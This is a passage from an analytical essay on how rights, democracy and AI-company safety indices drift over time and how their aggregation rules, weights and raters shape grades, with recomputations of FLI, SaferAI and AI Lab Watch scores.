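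He treated the records of extreme events differently for two reasons. Scholars who compile lists of massacres revise them when a historian or a truth commission finds something new, while monitors don't revise their old annual reports. A massacre is also much harder to overlook than a beating in a cell, so stricter monitoring should affect the count of massacres less.

To see what a rising cut-point does, suppose CIRI's coders score torture in Kestria, the invented country introduced at the start, on the same scale from 0 (frequent) to 2 (none). Kestria's true level in 1985 is 0, β is 1, and the cut-points are −1 and 1. By 2005 monitors have become better at finding torture, and both cut-points have risen by 1.

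| | True level | Cut-points | Chance of a 0 | Chance of a 1 | Chance of a 2 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 0 | −1 and 1 | 27% | 46% | 27% | 1.00 |
| 2005, same conduct | 0 | 0 and 2 | 50% | 38% | 12% | 0.62 |
| 2005, better conduct | 1 | 0 and 2 | 27% | 46% | 27% | 1.00 |

If Kestria's police behave exactly as they did twenty years earlier, the country's expected score falls from 1.00 to 0.62. If their behavior has improved, the score may not change, and Fariss thinks this happened to the world average.

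We can't distinguish between these explanations using the torture score alone, because the formula contains only the gap between the cut-point and the true level. If both rise by the same amount, the score doesn't change. Records of extreme events provide the missing information. If massacres become rarer while torture scores stay flat, the model will estimate that respect for rights has improved and that the reports have become stricter.

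Fariss ran the model on 9,267 country-years from 1949 to 2010. Estimated average respect for rights hardly changed after the 1970s when the cut-points were fixed, but when they could move, it got worse until the late 1970s and then improved. The version with moving cut-points also fitted the data better, scoring 53,706 against 55,027 on a standard measure that penalises complicated models. Lower scores are better on this measure, and a difference of 10 is already substantial.

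Some report-based indicators showed no drift in their cut-points, including CIRI's score for political imprisonment and a torture scale that covers only 1995 to 2005. The result for political imprisonment is good evidence for the theory, because Amnesty was founded to look for political prisoners and so had less room to look harder for them later.

Moving the cut-points also explains why Fariss is more optimistic than Hathaway about treaties. With fixed cut-points, countries that had ratified the Torture Convention looked worse than others with similar wealth, population, democracy and past conduct. With moving cut-points, they looked better, although the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.098).

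### Do massacres and beatings measure the same thing?

Cingranelli and Filippov (2018), in *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?*, tested where the improvement in Fariss's model came from. They replaced the real scores for torture, political imprisonment and the other lesser abuses with random numbers, and the improving trend was identical. They then relaxed his assumptions so that every indicator could have a similar effect on the result, and the improvement vanished.

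Critics accused Fariss of giving heavy weight to rare mass killings. He denies this in *Supplementary Appendix*, an appendix to his later reply. An indicator's weight in his model is the parameter β, and the records of killings enter both versions of the model in the same way. The versions differ in whether the cut-points of the report-based scores can change over time.

Fariss seems to be right about the term and his critics about the substance. Once a score's cut-points can shift freely from year to year, the model can attribute any worldwide rise or fall in that score to changing standards. The score still helps rank countries within a year, but it adds almost nothing to a comparison between years. The trend has to come from the indicators whose cut-points stay fixed, most of which record mass killing, and that would explain why random numbers did no damage.

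The trend may still be right, but only if governments' abuses tend to rise and fall together. Suppose a government stops massacring villagers while its police go on beating suspects as often as before. Fariss's model will count the end of the massacres as a rise in respect for rights and attribute the unchanged torture score to stricter monitoring. That interpretation is wrong if governments give up conspicuous violence and keep the quieter kinds.

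Some evidence supports each view. Fariss cites his earlier work with Keith Schnakenberg, which found that the abuses CIRI covers tend to occur in the same years. But he also cites a study of the Philippines, where the authorities began making opponents disappear to avoid publicity about their other abuses.

Fariss (2019), in *Yes, Human Rights Practices Are Improving Over Time*, argues that his critics looked for drift in the wrong place. His claim is that Amnesty and the State Department changed how they write reports, not that academic coders changed how they read them. He also points out that a few of the sixteen indicators in the later version of his model, including CIRI's scores for political imprisonment and disappearance, improved without any correction. That helps his case because those scores are unrelated to genocide. But CIRI's score for unlawful killing stayed flat.

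David Richards rejected the whole theory in *The Myth of Information Effects in Human Rights Data* (2016), a response to Clark and Sikkink. He and Cingranelli built CIRI, whose scores are misleading if the theory is right, and Fariss built the model to correct them, so all three have a stake in the dispute.

In *Machine Learning Human Rights and Wrongs* (2019), Greene, Park and Colaresi tested for changing standards by training algorithms to predict the coders' scores from the text of the reports. If standards had stayed constant, the same words should have earned the same score in any year, and an algorithm trained on old reports should have predicted the scores of new ones well. The errors fitted changing standards better. In *Human Rights Are (Increasingly) Plural* (2020), the same researchers found that reports now distinguish more kinds of rights in finer detail.

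The second finding supports Fariss more directly than the first. An algorithm that links words to scores tests whether a phrase such as "some beatings" is now linked to a different score, either because coders treat it differently or report writers mean something else by it. It can't detect the simplest form of drift, in which the police beat the same number of people but the report mentions more of them.

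Some drift is very likely, given how much longer and more detailed the reports have become, but its size is unknown. The conclusion that drift has hidden a worldwide improvement depends on the assumption that massacres and genocides are a fair guide to how governments treat people in general, and researchers who agree on all the data still disagree about that assumption.

### The same argument about democracy

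Scholars of democracy are having a similar argument, except that here drift would have made a decline appear where there was none. V-Dem and Freedom House both report that democracy has been declining worldwide for more than a decade. Little and Meng (2024), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, noted that such findings rest largely on experts' judgment. They looked instead at facts that require less judgment, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and found little evidence of a global decline over the past decade.

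One explanation Little and Meng consider is that experts who keep reading about the death of democracy have started to mark the same conduct more harshly. Another is that leaders now undermine democracy in subtler ways that election results don't pick up. Little and Meng acknowledge that they can't rule out the second explanation, but they think the existing evidence doesn't justify it.

Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues (2024), researchers connected with V-Dem, replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*. They argued that the supposedly objective facts cover only part of what democracy means, and they disputed that biased experts had produced the decline. They have a point about coverage, since a government can buy up the television stations and pack the courts but still lose an occasional election.

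Fariss trusts records of massacres because the standard for recording them has hardly changed, and Little and Meng trust election results for much the same reason. Their critics answer that conduct can get worse, or fail to improve, in ways that such records leave out. More data of the same kind won't settle either dispute.

### Four editions of FLI's index

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has changed the indicators, companies and reviewers in every edition of its AI Safety Index. *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) used 42 indicators, more than any edition since.

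| Edition | Indicators | Companies | Reviewers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 42 | 6 | 7 | D+ (1.32) |
| July 2025 | 33 | 7 | 6 | C (2.10) |
| December 2025 | 35 | 8 | 8 | C+ (2.31) |
| July 2026 | 37 | 9 | 7 | C (2.28) |

The first two editions should probably not be compared at all, because so much changed between them. In 2024 the best grades for "transparency and communication" were Cs, for xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Anthropic got a D+ and OpenAI a D-. Seven months later, in July 2025, the domain had been renamed "information sharing", and Anthropic got an A-, OpenAI a B and Zhipu a D. The two domains probably measured different things, since OpenAI is unlikely to have become that much more open in seven months. Its rise from D- to B added about 0.38 to its overall score, roughly half of its total gain.

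The totals also don't reflect some of the later changes. FLI's count rose only from 33 to 35 between July and December 2025, but comparing the two lists shows that FLI staff dropped two tests of how well models resist attack and added a set of benchmarks and three items about signing public commitments or statements. They also moved the item on lobbying from the governance domain to information sharing.

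Moving the lobbying item may have changed the governance grades considerably. FLI described Anthropic as relatively supportive of AI safety laws, and urged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to lobby less against them. Without that item, Anthropic's governance grade should fall and the other two should rise. Anthropic's did fall, from A- to B-, while OpenAI's rose from C- to C+ and DeepMind's from D to C-. In the same edition, FLI credited Anthropic with improving its governance by sharing more about its whistleblowing policy, so the three-step drop in its grade may not reflect worse governance.

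Industry averages are also hard to compare over time because the list of graded companies keeps growing. The average score fell from 1.56 in December 2025 to 1.27 in July 2026, but it would have fallen only to 1.39 without Mistral, which FLI had not graded before.

Even so, Future of Life Institute staff argue that they kept the indicators stable enough in 2026 to track each company's progress, and the results table has arrows for companies whose letter grade changed. The arrows are a poor guide to how much a company's score changed. OpenAI got a downward arrow because its score fell by 0.03, which moved it from C+ to C. DeepMind's score fell by 0.07 and Alibaba Cloud's by 0.11, but neither got an arrow because their letter grades stayed the same.

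### Why did OpenAI's grade fall?

OpenAI might have got a lower score because it behaved worse, because of the two new items, or because the panel became stricter or better informed.

The role of the new items is the easiest to check. Both are in the current harms domain, where one covers major safety incidents and the other covers military use. OpenAI's grade in that domain rose from a C- in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) to a C in July 2026.

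FLI doesn't publish a total for the other five domains, whose indicators stayed the same, but the published figures give a range for how much that total changed. OpenAI's six domain scores added up to 6 × 2.31 = 13.86 in December and 6 × 2.28 = 13.68 in July, a fall of 0.18. If FLI uses the same cut-offs for domains as for overall grades, a C- covers scores from 1.7 to just under 2.0 and a C covers 2.0 to just under 2.3. OpenAI's current harms score must then have risen by between 0 and 0.6 when its grade went from C- to C. The other five scores must have fallen by between 0.18 and 0.78 in total, or about 0.04 to 0.16 each on average.

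The same calculation works for all eight companies that appeared in both editions. (Rounding in the published scores could move these limits by about 0.01.)

| Company | Change in overall score | Average change in the five unchanged domains | FLI's arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | +0.22 | +0.32 to +0.46 | up |
| Anthropic | −0.01 | −0.15 to −0.01 | none |
| OpenAI | −0.03 | −0.16 to −0.04 | down |
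| Google DeepMind | −0.07 | −0.14 to −0.02 | none |
| Alibaba Cloud | −0.11 | −0.27 to −0.13 | none |
| Z.ai | −0.24 | −0.49 to −0.37 | down |
| xAI | −0.52 | −0.76 to −0.48 | down |
| DeepSeek | −0.55 | −0.60 to −0.46 | down |

On unchanged indicators, every company except Meta seems to have gone down, though Anthropic's fall may be no more than rounding. New items can't explain that. (They may still have cost OpenAI its C+. It needed only another 0.12 in current harms to keep it, and reviewers mentioned a lawsuit over a user's death.)

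When nearly every company's score falls at once, the whole industry may have got worse. FLI's reviewers thought it had in one respect, since the leading companies had weakened their promises to pause. But that weakening should show up most clearly in the safety frameworks domain, where OpenAI kept its C+ and Anthropic rose from C+ to B-.

The grades for risk assessment are easier to explain by a stricter panel. OpenAI fell from B to C+ in the very edition in which FLI named it the leader in that domain, for its broad set of evaluations and its use of outside testers. Anthropic fell from B to C+ as well, and Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai all dropped to F. FLI wrote that the leaders had "maintained" documented evaluation processes, an odd word when two of the three had just dropped two steps. (The third, DeepMind, stayed at C+.)

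Some of that decline may be real. In July 2025 FLI praised Anthropic for running the only trials with human participants that tested whether its models could help people cause biological harm. A year later FLI found that no company had run such trials on the flagship models it assessed. But this change affects only one of the domain's six indicators, and it can't explain OpenAI's fall if OpenAI hadn't run such trials earlier.

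FLI also gave its reviewers reasons to be stricter in 2026, similar to those Fariss found among human rights monitors. Its survey asked for the first time about outside testers' financial and other ties to the companies they test, and reviewers then criticised paid testing as less independent. Its briefing material added state laws from California, New York and Illinois as a reference point, so a practice that once looked generous could now look like a legal minimum. Although FLI told reviewers that the laws did not set grading thresholds, people find it hard to ignore a baseline they have seen.

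The panel changed too, with two of the eight reviewers from December 2025 leaving and one new reviewer joining. FLI calls the panel largely unchanged, which is fair, but OpenAI's score fell by only 0.03, and one strict reviewer in a single domain can lower a company's overall score by about 0.04. Replacing one reviewer could therefore explain the whole drop. The evidence that standards tightened in general is decent, but it is sensible to treat OpenAI's score as unchanged.

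Larger changes in score deserve more attention, but they are also hard to interpret. xAI answered FLI's survey in December but not in July, and its score fell by 0.52. Meta answered in July but not in December, and its score rose by 0.22. Either company may have changed its practices, but reviewers also had more information about Meta and less about xAI. DeepSeek answered neither time, and its score went from 0.37 to 1.02 and back to 0.47 over three editions. It seems unlikely that its safety practices improved and then collapsed within a year.

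### The Transparency Index and SaferAI

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index has moved even more, from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024 and then down to 41 in December 2025.

The index's second edition kept the same 100 indicators, but its researchers asked companies to submit reports instead of gathering all the evidence themselves. In those reports, companies disclosed new information on about 17 indicators on average. This is a real improvement on a transparency index, because publishing information is the conduct it is meant to measure. The same change would be a worrying source of drift in a safety index, since the companies' practices may not have changed.

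The fall to 41 is harder to interpret. The researchers redesigned the index for 2025, adding indicators on how companies acquire data, how people use the models and how companies monitor that use. The number of indicators stayed at 100, so some older ones must have been dropped or merged. The researchers also graded Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time. Without xAI and Midjourney, which scored 14 each, the average for the other eleven companies would be about 46, so the newcomers account for some of the 17-point drop. The averages can't show how much of the rest comes from harder questions and how much from companies' growing secrecy. The 2025 edition nevertheless presents the drop as a loss of earlier progress.

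Since its first ratings in 2024, SaferAI has narrowed its scope to what companies write in their safety frameworks. A company that did good work but didn't describe it in its framework could have lost marks between the two versions without changing anything. It is therefore best not to compare the 2024 ratings with later ones.

### Linking one edition to the next

Raters can do several things to make editions comparable, and none of them requires Fariss's statistics.

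Raters can mark old evidence again under the current rules. FLI is well placed to do this because it publishes the evidence sheets its reviewers used. OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 in December 2025 to 2.28 in July 2026. Suppose the July panel marked the December sheets again and gave them 2.20. Stricter marking would then account for a fall of 0.11 and OpenAI's newer evidence for a rise of 0.08, so the lower published score would have hidden an improvement.

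Re-marking can't recover what nobody wrote down. A coder who reads the 1981 report on Guatemala today still has only 329 words about torture, so re-marking would miss the drift that most concerns Fariss. FLI's old evidence sheets have the same weakness, because they contain no answers to questions that FLI first asked in 2026. The new panel could judge the old conduct only from what those sheets recorded.

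Reviewers can also grade the same invented company in every edition, using the kind of vignette that V-Dem gives its experts. If the company gets 2.0 one year and 1.8 the next, the panel has become stricter by 0.2, because the company hasn't changed. Reviewers may remember their earlier grade, and a single case might be unusual, so it would be better to use several invented companies and replace one or two in each edition. With less work, FLI could report how the average grade changed among reviewers who graded the same domain in both December 2025 and July 2026, since six of the seven people on the July panel had also served in December. That would remove the effect of people joining and leaving, but not the effect of the same people becoming stricter.

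The simplest fix is to publish a separate score for the items that haven't changed. The Transparency Index could do this easily, because each of its indicators is worth one point. FLI can't do it item by item, because its reviewers grade whole domains, but it could at least publish domain scores to two decimal places. Letter grades alone can be misleading. In July 2026 DeepMind rose two steps in information sharing, fell one step in safety frameworks and kept the same letter in the other four domains. Its letters suggested a slight improvement, but its overall score fell by 0.07.

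If an index published only a score based on unchanged items, that score would become less useful every year. FLI had good reasons to add military use in 2026, and an index that could never add items would still be limited to those it used in 2024. The current grade can include the new items as long as the comparison with last year leaves them out.

There is also a case for letting standards rise when rating AI developers. A beating in 1981 was as bad as a beating in 2001, so a stricter standard in a human rights index distorts the comparison. But the same AI safeguard may protect people less well as models become more powerful. Outside testing that was thorough enough for a model released in 2024 may be far too little for one that can find thousands of unknown software flaws by itself. If a panel gives the same testing a lower mark in 2026, its standards might have drifted, or it might be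 correctly accounting for the greater risk. FLI tells its reviewers to use absolute standards, but it doesn't say whether that means the same amount of safety work each year or enough work for the models each company now builds. Until it does, a lower grade could mean that a company is doing less, or that the risks have grown while its safety work has stayed the same.

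## How should many findings become one grade?

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a B+ for information sharing and a D+ for existential safety. It averaged these with four other domain grades to get an overall grade of C+. If it had used the lowest grade instead, Anthropic would have received a D+ overall on the same evidence.

The rules that rights indices and AI scorecards use to combine findings differ mainly in how much strength in one area can make up for weakness in another.

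| Rule | Example | Can a good score on one item make up for a bad score on another? |
|---|---|---|
| One overall judgement | Political Terror Scale (PTS) | As far as the coder thinks it should |
| Sum | CIRI's total for four abuses, from 0 to 8 | Yes, point for point |
| Weighted average | Freedom House, AI Lab Watch | Yes, but some items count for more |
| Worst score | Wood and Gibney's comparison of the PTS with CIRI, which uses the worse of a country's two PTS scores | No |
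| Best score | SaferAI, for criteria that are alternatives | Yes, completely |
| Latent variable | Fariss's scores, which Our World in Data's *Physical Integrity Rights Score* (2022) republishes | Yes, at a rate estimated from the data |

Freedom House simply adds up its answers to 25 questions. Ten are about political rights and fifteen are about civil liberties, so civil liberties carry 60% of the weight.

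*Conceptualizing and Measuring Democracy* (Munck and Verkuilen, 2002) argues that the makers of an index should first explain how the parts of the concept they are measuring relate to each other, and then choose a rule for combining scores that matches. Suppose democracy requires both that adults can vote and that their votes can remove the government. North Korean adults can vote, but their votes can't remove the government. An average would give North Korea half marks, while the worst-score rule would correctly give it zero.

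The best-score rule suits parts that can replace each other. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, for example, give full marks to a company that promises robust testing by outsiders but not by its own staff. Averages and sums suit parts that each do some good without the others.

### The dispute over CIRI's total

Wood and Gibney object that adding up separate abuses is too kind to a violent government that happens to avoid one of them. Their clearest case is the Central African Republic in 2006. Government forces fighting rebels killed hundreds of unarmed civilians and tortured or raped scores more, but there were no reports of disappearances, and the government held fairly few political prisoners. (In this table, as in their article, CIRI's scores run the opposite way from usual, so higher is worse.)

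| Country and year | Disappearance | Killing | Torture | Political imprisonment | CIRI total (of 8) | PTS (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central African Republic, 2006 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Brazil, 2006 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Yugoslavia, 1994 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Tajikistan, 1996 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 3 |

The Central African Republic scored 0 for disappearances, so its total could not have gone above 6 even if its soldiers had killed ten times as many people, because the score for killing stops rising at 2 once there are fifty victims. Brazil got a worse total because it also had some disappearances. Its police had killed hundreds of people too, but most of the victims were suspected criminals, and under the PTS, indiscriminate killing counts as more serious.

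Some of Wood and Gibney's other cases are weaker. They attribute Yugoslavia's middling total to the lack of disappearances and the small number of killings. But CIRI also gave Yugoslavia a 1 for torture, even though Amnesty reported that the authorities had tortured or abused thousands of people. That is a disagreement about how to score torture, which a different aggregation rule wouldn't settle.

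The objection may not affect many countries very much. Among the 3,771 cases they compared, Wood and Gibney found 95 in which CIRI recorded frequent torture but none of the other three abuses. The PTS was harsher in these cases, probably by about a third of a level on average. (The article puts the gap at 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. That can't be right, because CIRI's total in such cases converts to 0.25 and the PTS can't go above 1. The intended figure was probably 0.082.)

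Wood and Gibney also imagine one government that shoots 100 union members at a rally and another that imprisons 100, tortures them and then kills them. The PTS would score the two about equally, while CIRI would score the second much worse. They count this against CIRI, but its scoring seems at least as reasonable, since most people would rather be shot than tortured first and then killed. They have a better point that CIRI's total doesn't show whether the same people suffered all three abuses. It would be the same if the second government had imprisoned 100 people, tortured a different 100 and killed another 100.

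Cingranelli and Richards (2010), in *The Cingranelli and Richards (CIRI) Human Rights Data Project*, replied that users can break their index down into its parts, that other researchers can replicate it from public coding rules, and that tests have shown that the four abuses lie along a single dimension. The last point bears most directly on adding scores, because if governments generally take up abuses in the same order, two countries with the same total will usually have similar records, and the sum loses little information.

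According to Wood and Gibney, CIRI's creators proposed a sequence of abuses that runs from political imprisonment to torture, then killing, then disappearance. Wood and Gibney doubt that this sequence exists. They also ask why CIRI counts a political imprisonment the same as a political killing if abuses do become more serious along the sequence.

The two sides disagree less about the separate scores. Wood and Gibney call them CIRI's most significant contribution and recommend CIRI to anyone studying particular types of abuse. A researcher who dislikes CIRI's total can ignore it and combine the four scores differently. Researchers can't do that with the PTS because its coders don't record separate scores for torture and killing. So it makes sense to publish the separate scores even if the total is questionable.

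### Equal weights are still weights

*CIRIGHTS* (Mark, Filippov and Cingranelli, 2024) extended the adding method to 25 rights. A country gets four points for each right it fully respects, two if there are minor violations and none if violations are widespread, for a total out of 100. Canada and Sweden scored highest, with 96, and Iran scored lowest, with 2.

This index gives protection from mass atrocity and the minimum wage four points each. A government that committed widespread atrocities but respected the other 24 rights perfectly would score 96, the same as Canada. Such a government is unlikely to exist, because one that massacres people will probably also censor the press and rig its courts. The index therefore relies, as CIRI's does, on abuses tending to occur together.

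Mark and colleagues avoid weights because researchers would disagree about them, and they invite users to add their own. But their choice of items already gives some kinds of rights more weight than others. The list has eight worker rights and five rights against physical abuse (killing, torture, disappearance, political imprisonment and atrocity), so the first group counts for 32 points and the second for 20.

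Population raises a similar problem. Partly because East Timor had only about 900,000 people, the PTS gave it a 4 for 2006, when thirty or forty people died during and after a crackdown on a protest. It gave India the same score for 2004, although CIRI put India in its worst class. Cingranelli and Richards objected that adjusting for population makes some deaths count more than others. Anyone who counts incidents at AI companies also has to decide whether to adjust for the number of users, because a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will probably have more incidents than a small rival even if each conversation is safer.

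### Recomputing the July 2026 grades

Within each domain, FLI's method resembles the PTS, because a reviewer weighs all the evidence and assigns one grade. Across domains it resembles CIRI, because FLI gives the six scores equal weight. Outsiders can combine the six published letter grades differently, but they can't change how the reviewers weighed the indicators.

On FLI's scale a B+ is worth 3.3, a B 3.0, a B- 2.7, and so on down to 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F. Anthropic's letters give

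(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) ÷ 6 = 2.55.

The published score is 2.66. It differs because FLI rounds down when it converts a score to a letter, so a domain score of 2.6 appears as a C+ and counts here as 2.3. Companies with several Fs lose the most, since an F can stand for anything below 0.7.

| Company | Published score | Equal weights, from letters | Current harms given half the weight | Existential safety given half the weight | Weakest domain |
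|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.61 | 2.05 | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 2.06 | 1.78 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 1.97 | 1.57 | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.05 | 0.91 | 0.63 | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.02 | 0.34 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.68 | 1.09 | 0.41 | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.27 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.14 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 | F |

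The order of the top three companies hardly depends on the domain weights. Anthropic's letter grade is at least as good as OpenAI's in every domain, and OpenAI's is at least as good as DeepMind's, so no set of weights could reverse that order if the overall grade were based on the letters alone.

The letter grades hide decimals, so some weightings could still put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic overall. FLI names OpenAI as the leader in risk assessment, where both companies have a C+, so its lead there must be less than 0.4. Even with a lead that large, risk assessment would need about 57% of the total weight for OpenAI to overtake Anthropic, assuming the other domains shared the rest equally, and few people would defend that weighting.

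The lower rankings are less secure. Meta beats Z.ai in four domains and ties in existential safety, but Z.ai is a full grade ahead in current harms, with a C- to Meta's D-. Based on the letter grades, Z.ai overtakes Meta if current harms gets more than about 44% of the weight, though the unpublished decimals could put the threshold anywhere from about 38% to 49%. Current harms now gets 17%, but someone who thinks a safety grade should mostly reflect how today's products affect people might choose a weight above the threshold.

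Someone who cares only about catastrophes might instead drop current harms from the grade. Based on letter grades, xAI would then rise from seventh place to fifth, ahead of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, although the decimal scores could reverse this.

Weights affect the grades more than the ranking. If existential safety had half the weight, Anthropic would get a C, OpenAI a C- and DeepMind a D+, and Meta would fail. A headline such as "no company gets better than a C" can therefore depend on a weighting decision even when the ranking doesn't.

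The weakest-domain rule gives two D+s, a D and six Fs. Existential safety is every company's lowest grade, or ties for the lowest, so this rule reproduces the existential safety column and discards the other five. Its results would also depend entirely on the reviewers who graded that domain.

### The weights in SaferAI and AI Lab Watch

Stelling and colleagues group their criteria into four dimensions and weight the dimensions equally. Within each dimension, they weight the criteria by how important they think each is for managing risk.

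| | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Peer ceiling | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI in Stelling and colleagues' ranking comes from governance, which has 25% of the weight. If that fell below about 19%, with the other dimensions sharing the rest equally, OpenAI would come first. OpenAI would also lead, by 28% to 21%, if each company were graded on its weakest dimension. The order of the top two is much more fragile than in FLI's ranking. Governance also had a different first scorer from the other dimensions.

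The researchers took the highest mark that any of the twelve companies received on each criterion and combined these marks using the usual weights. The result was a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company could get by matching the best competitor on each criterion. This is useful evidence against companies that call a commitment impractical, because at least one competitor has already made it.

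But 54% is probably slightly too high as an estimate of the best current practice. The highest of twelve marks is more likely than the others to reflect generous scoring, and the calculation uses the highest mark 65 times. The figure also doesn't prove that one company could manage everything at once, though few of the commitments seem to conflict.

AI Lab Watch (2025) makes its weights easier to see. In July 2025 it had seven categories, weighted 27% for risk assessment, 21% for preventing scheming (an AI system secretly working against its developers), 14% for boosting safety research, 12% each for preventing misuse and preparing for extreme security, 8% for sharing information about risks, and 6% for planning. Its author, Zach Stein-Perlman, calls the weights and scores "largely judgment calls".

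Critics of the site's original 2024 version objected to many of those judgments. They said it counted much the same alignment research under several headings. Counting the same work under three headings has about the same effect as tripling its weight. The critics also said that the site gave more credit for having someone work on a favoured research topic than for attacking models to find their flaws. They thought that half the marks for internal governance went to whistleblower policies and the absence of non-disparagement agreements, with none for a chief risk officer or an internal audit committee.

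Stein-Perlman rebuilt the scorecard in 2025, but some readers still questioned its numbers. In the comments on *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, one asked why the site had so many numbers if Stein-Perlman didn't feel great about them. He replied that they conveyed a lot of real information and that he knew of no better design. Another reader asked him to drop the percentages, saying they rested on guesswork, and asked what a score of 100% or 37% would mean.

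The weights on the seven categories turn out to matter very little for the leading companies.

| Rule | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Lab Watch's weights | 27% | 21% | 17% | 5% |
| Equal weights | 26% | 20% | 15% | 4% |
| Weakest category | 3% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

This doesn't answer the complaint about what the percentages mean, and it tests only the weights between categories. A reader who disagrees with the criteria for good risk assessment won't find Anthropic's 44% in that category any more convincing.

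DeepMind passes Anthropic under the weakest-category rule, but only by one point, and both scores are close to zero. More importantly, an average of 27% hides the fact that each of the four companies has at least one category in which it has done almost nothing that Stein-Perlman was looking for.

### When should one failure cap the grade?

METR found that companies promise in their safety policies to secure model weights against theft and to add safeguards to the model they offer the public as models approach dangerous capabilities. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* explains why stopping extremists from misusing a model takes both. The company has to block dangerous requests made through its own service and keep the weights from extremists, who could otherwise run the model without those blocks.

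A small calculation shows the effect of averaging. Suppose an attacker can try both routes and succeeds if either protection fails, and the two protections work or fail independently.

| Invented company | Chance the service's safeguards hold | Chance the weights stay secure | Average | Chance both hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maple | 95% | 20% | 57.5% | 19% |
| Willow | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |

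Maple has the better average but is more likely to let the attacker in. The worst-score rule ranks the two correctly, although it exaggerates the difference (20% against 50%). Multiplying the two chances is right here because it matches how the protections work together. Nobody has reliable probabilities like these for a real company, so a cap on the grade may be the best practical substitute.

Averaging is easier to defend for things like bug bounties, support for outside researchers and published rules for model behaviour, because each does some good by itself and strength in one can reasonably make up for weakness in another. Averaging across all six of FLI's domains is harder to defend. A company could fall from a D+ to an F in existential safety and keep its overall score by rising from an F to a D+ in information sharing, but publishing more documents doesn't help it control a dangerous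 model.

Averages are also less sensitive to mistakes. Suppose a company deserves a C in all six domains, and the panel has a one-in-four chance of marking each domain a step too low. The chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.75⁶, or about 82%, so a weakest-domain rule would usually give the company a lower grade than it deserves. Each mistake would lower an average by only about 0.05, and an overly generous mark in another domain could offset it.

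A cap should therefore apply only to a short list of failures, and only when there is strong evidence that one has happened. Confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights is a good candidate for the list. The rater could limit a company to a D while thieves hold the weights of a model the rater considers dangerous, however well the company does elsewhere. A low mark for security is a much worse trigger, because it often means only that the company has published little. In the White House commitments study, a cap based on low security marks would have applied to eleven of the sixteen companies, some of which may have had good security.

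Even a cap triggered by a confirmed theft would give companies a reason to hide thefts, since reporting one would lower their grade. The rater could reduce this problem by setting a lower cap for companies that conceal a theft than for those that report it promptly.

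## Does it matter who the raters are?

Raymond Gastil scored the world's countries for Freedom House from 1972 to 1989, almost alone, with uncredited help from his wife, Jeanette. In 1990 he said he had relied on "hunches and intuitions", according to Bush's *Should we trust democracy ratings?* (2017). Outsiders couldn't check those hunches, and critics suspected that Freedom House, an American organisation with ties to Washington, rated countries friendly to the United States more favourably.

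Generous raters change the ranking of countries only if they are more generous to some than to others. If they favor American allies, for example, researchers who use the scores may conclude that an alliance with the United States makes a country freer.

### Freedom House's money

In *Freedom House Ratings' Distortion by US Attitude*, Royce puts the US government's share of Freedom House's funding at 38% in 1991–92 and 92% in 2020–21. He also cites research by the political scientist Sarah Bush, who found biographies for six of Freedom House's executive directors. All six, like Gastil, had worked for the US government or military.

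Foundations, individuals and corporations paid the full cost of the latest *Freedom in the World*, according to Freedom House's *NEW REPORT* (2026). Private support isn't new. Freedom House's *FIW 2016 Acknowledgements* (2016) thanked several foundations at a time when the US government supplied more than four-fifths of the organisation's funding. Private money for one report doesn't remove every reason for bias, because its staff might still hesitate to offend a government that pays for their colleagues' work.

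### Separating slant from real differences

Nobody has a true measure of freedom to set beside Gastil's scores. Bollen and Paxton (2000), in *Subjective Measures of Liberal Democracy*, got round this by comparing him with two other judges for 1972 to 1988. Leonard Sussman, also at Freedom House, rated the freedom of the press and broadcasting. Arthur Banks, an academic, rated such things as whether opposition groups could operate. Bollen and Paxton treated each rating as a sum:

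rating = real level of democracy + judge's slant + random error.

The model also estimates how strongly each rating depends on the country's real level and on the judge's slant. If all the judges give Hungary low scores, the model attributes that to Hungary. If Gastil's scores for Hungary are low and Banks's are not, it attributes the difference to the judges. It needs at least two ratings from each judge to tell a consistent slant from a single odd score.

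By this method, the real level of democracy explained about 94% of the variation in Gastil's scores for political rights. Slant explained roughly 10% of the variation in his scores for civil liberties. Bollen and Paxton found that in 1980 the slant was 0.88 standard deviations less favourable to communist countries than to comparable others, a difference of roughly one point out of ten on civil liberties. By 1988 the difference had shrunk to 0.38 standard deviations and was no longer clearly distinguishable from zero. Gastil's slant favoured Catholic countries and monarchies.

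Banks leaned the other way on communism, by 0.82 standard deviations in 1980. Bollen and Paxton estimated a correlation of about 0.79 between Sussman's slant and Gastil's, so a second rater from the same office would have been a poor check on the first. News coverage of a country made little difference to any judge's slant, which suggests the slant came from the judges and not from gaps in what they read.

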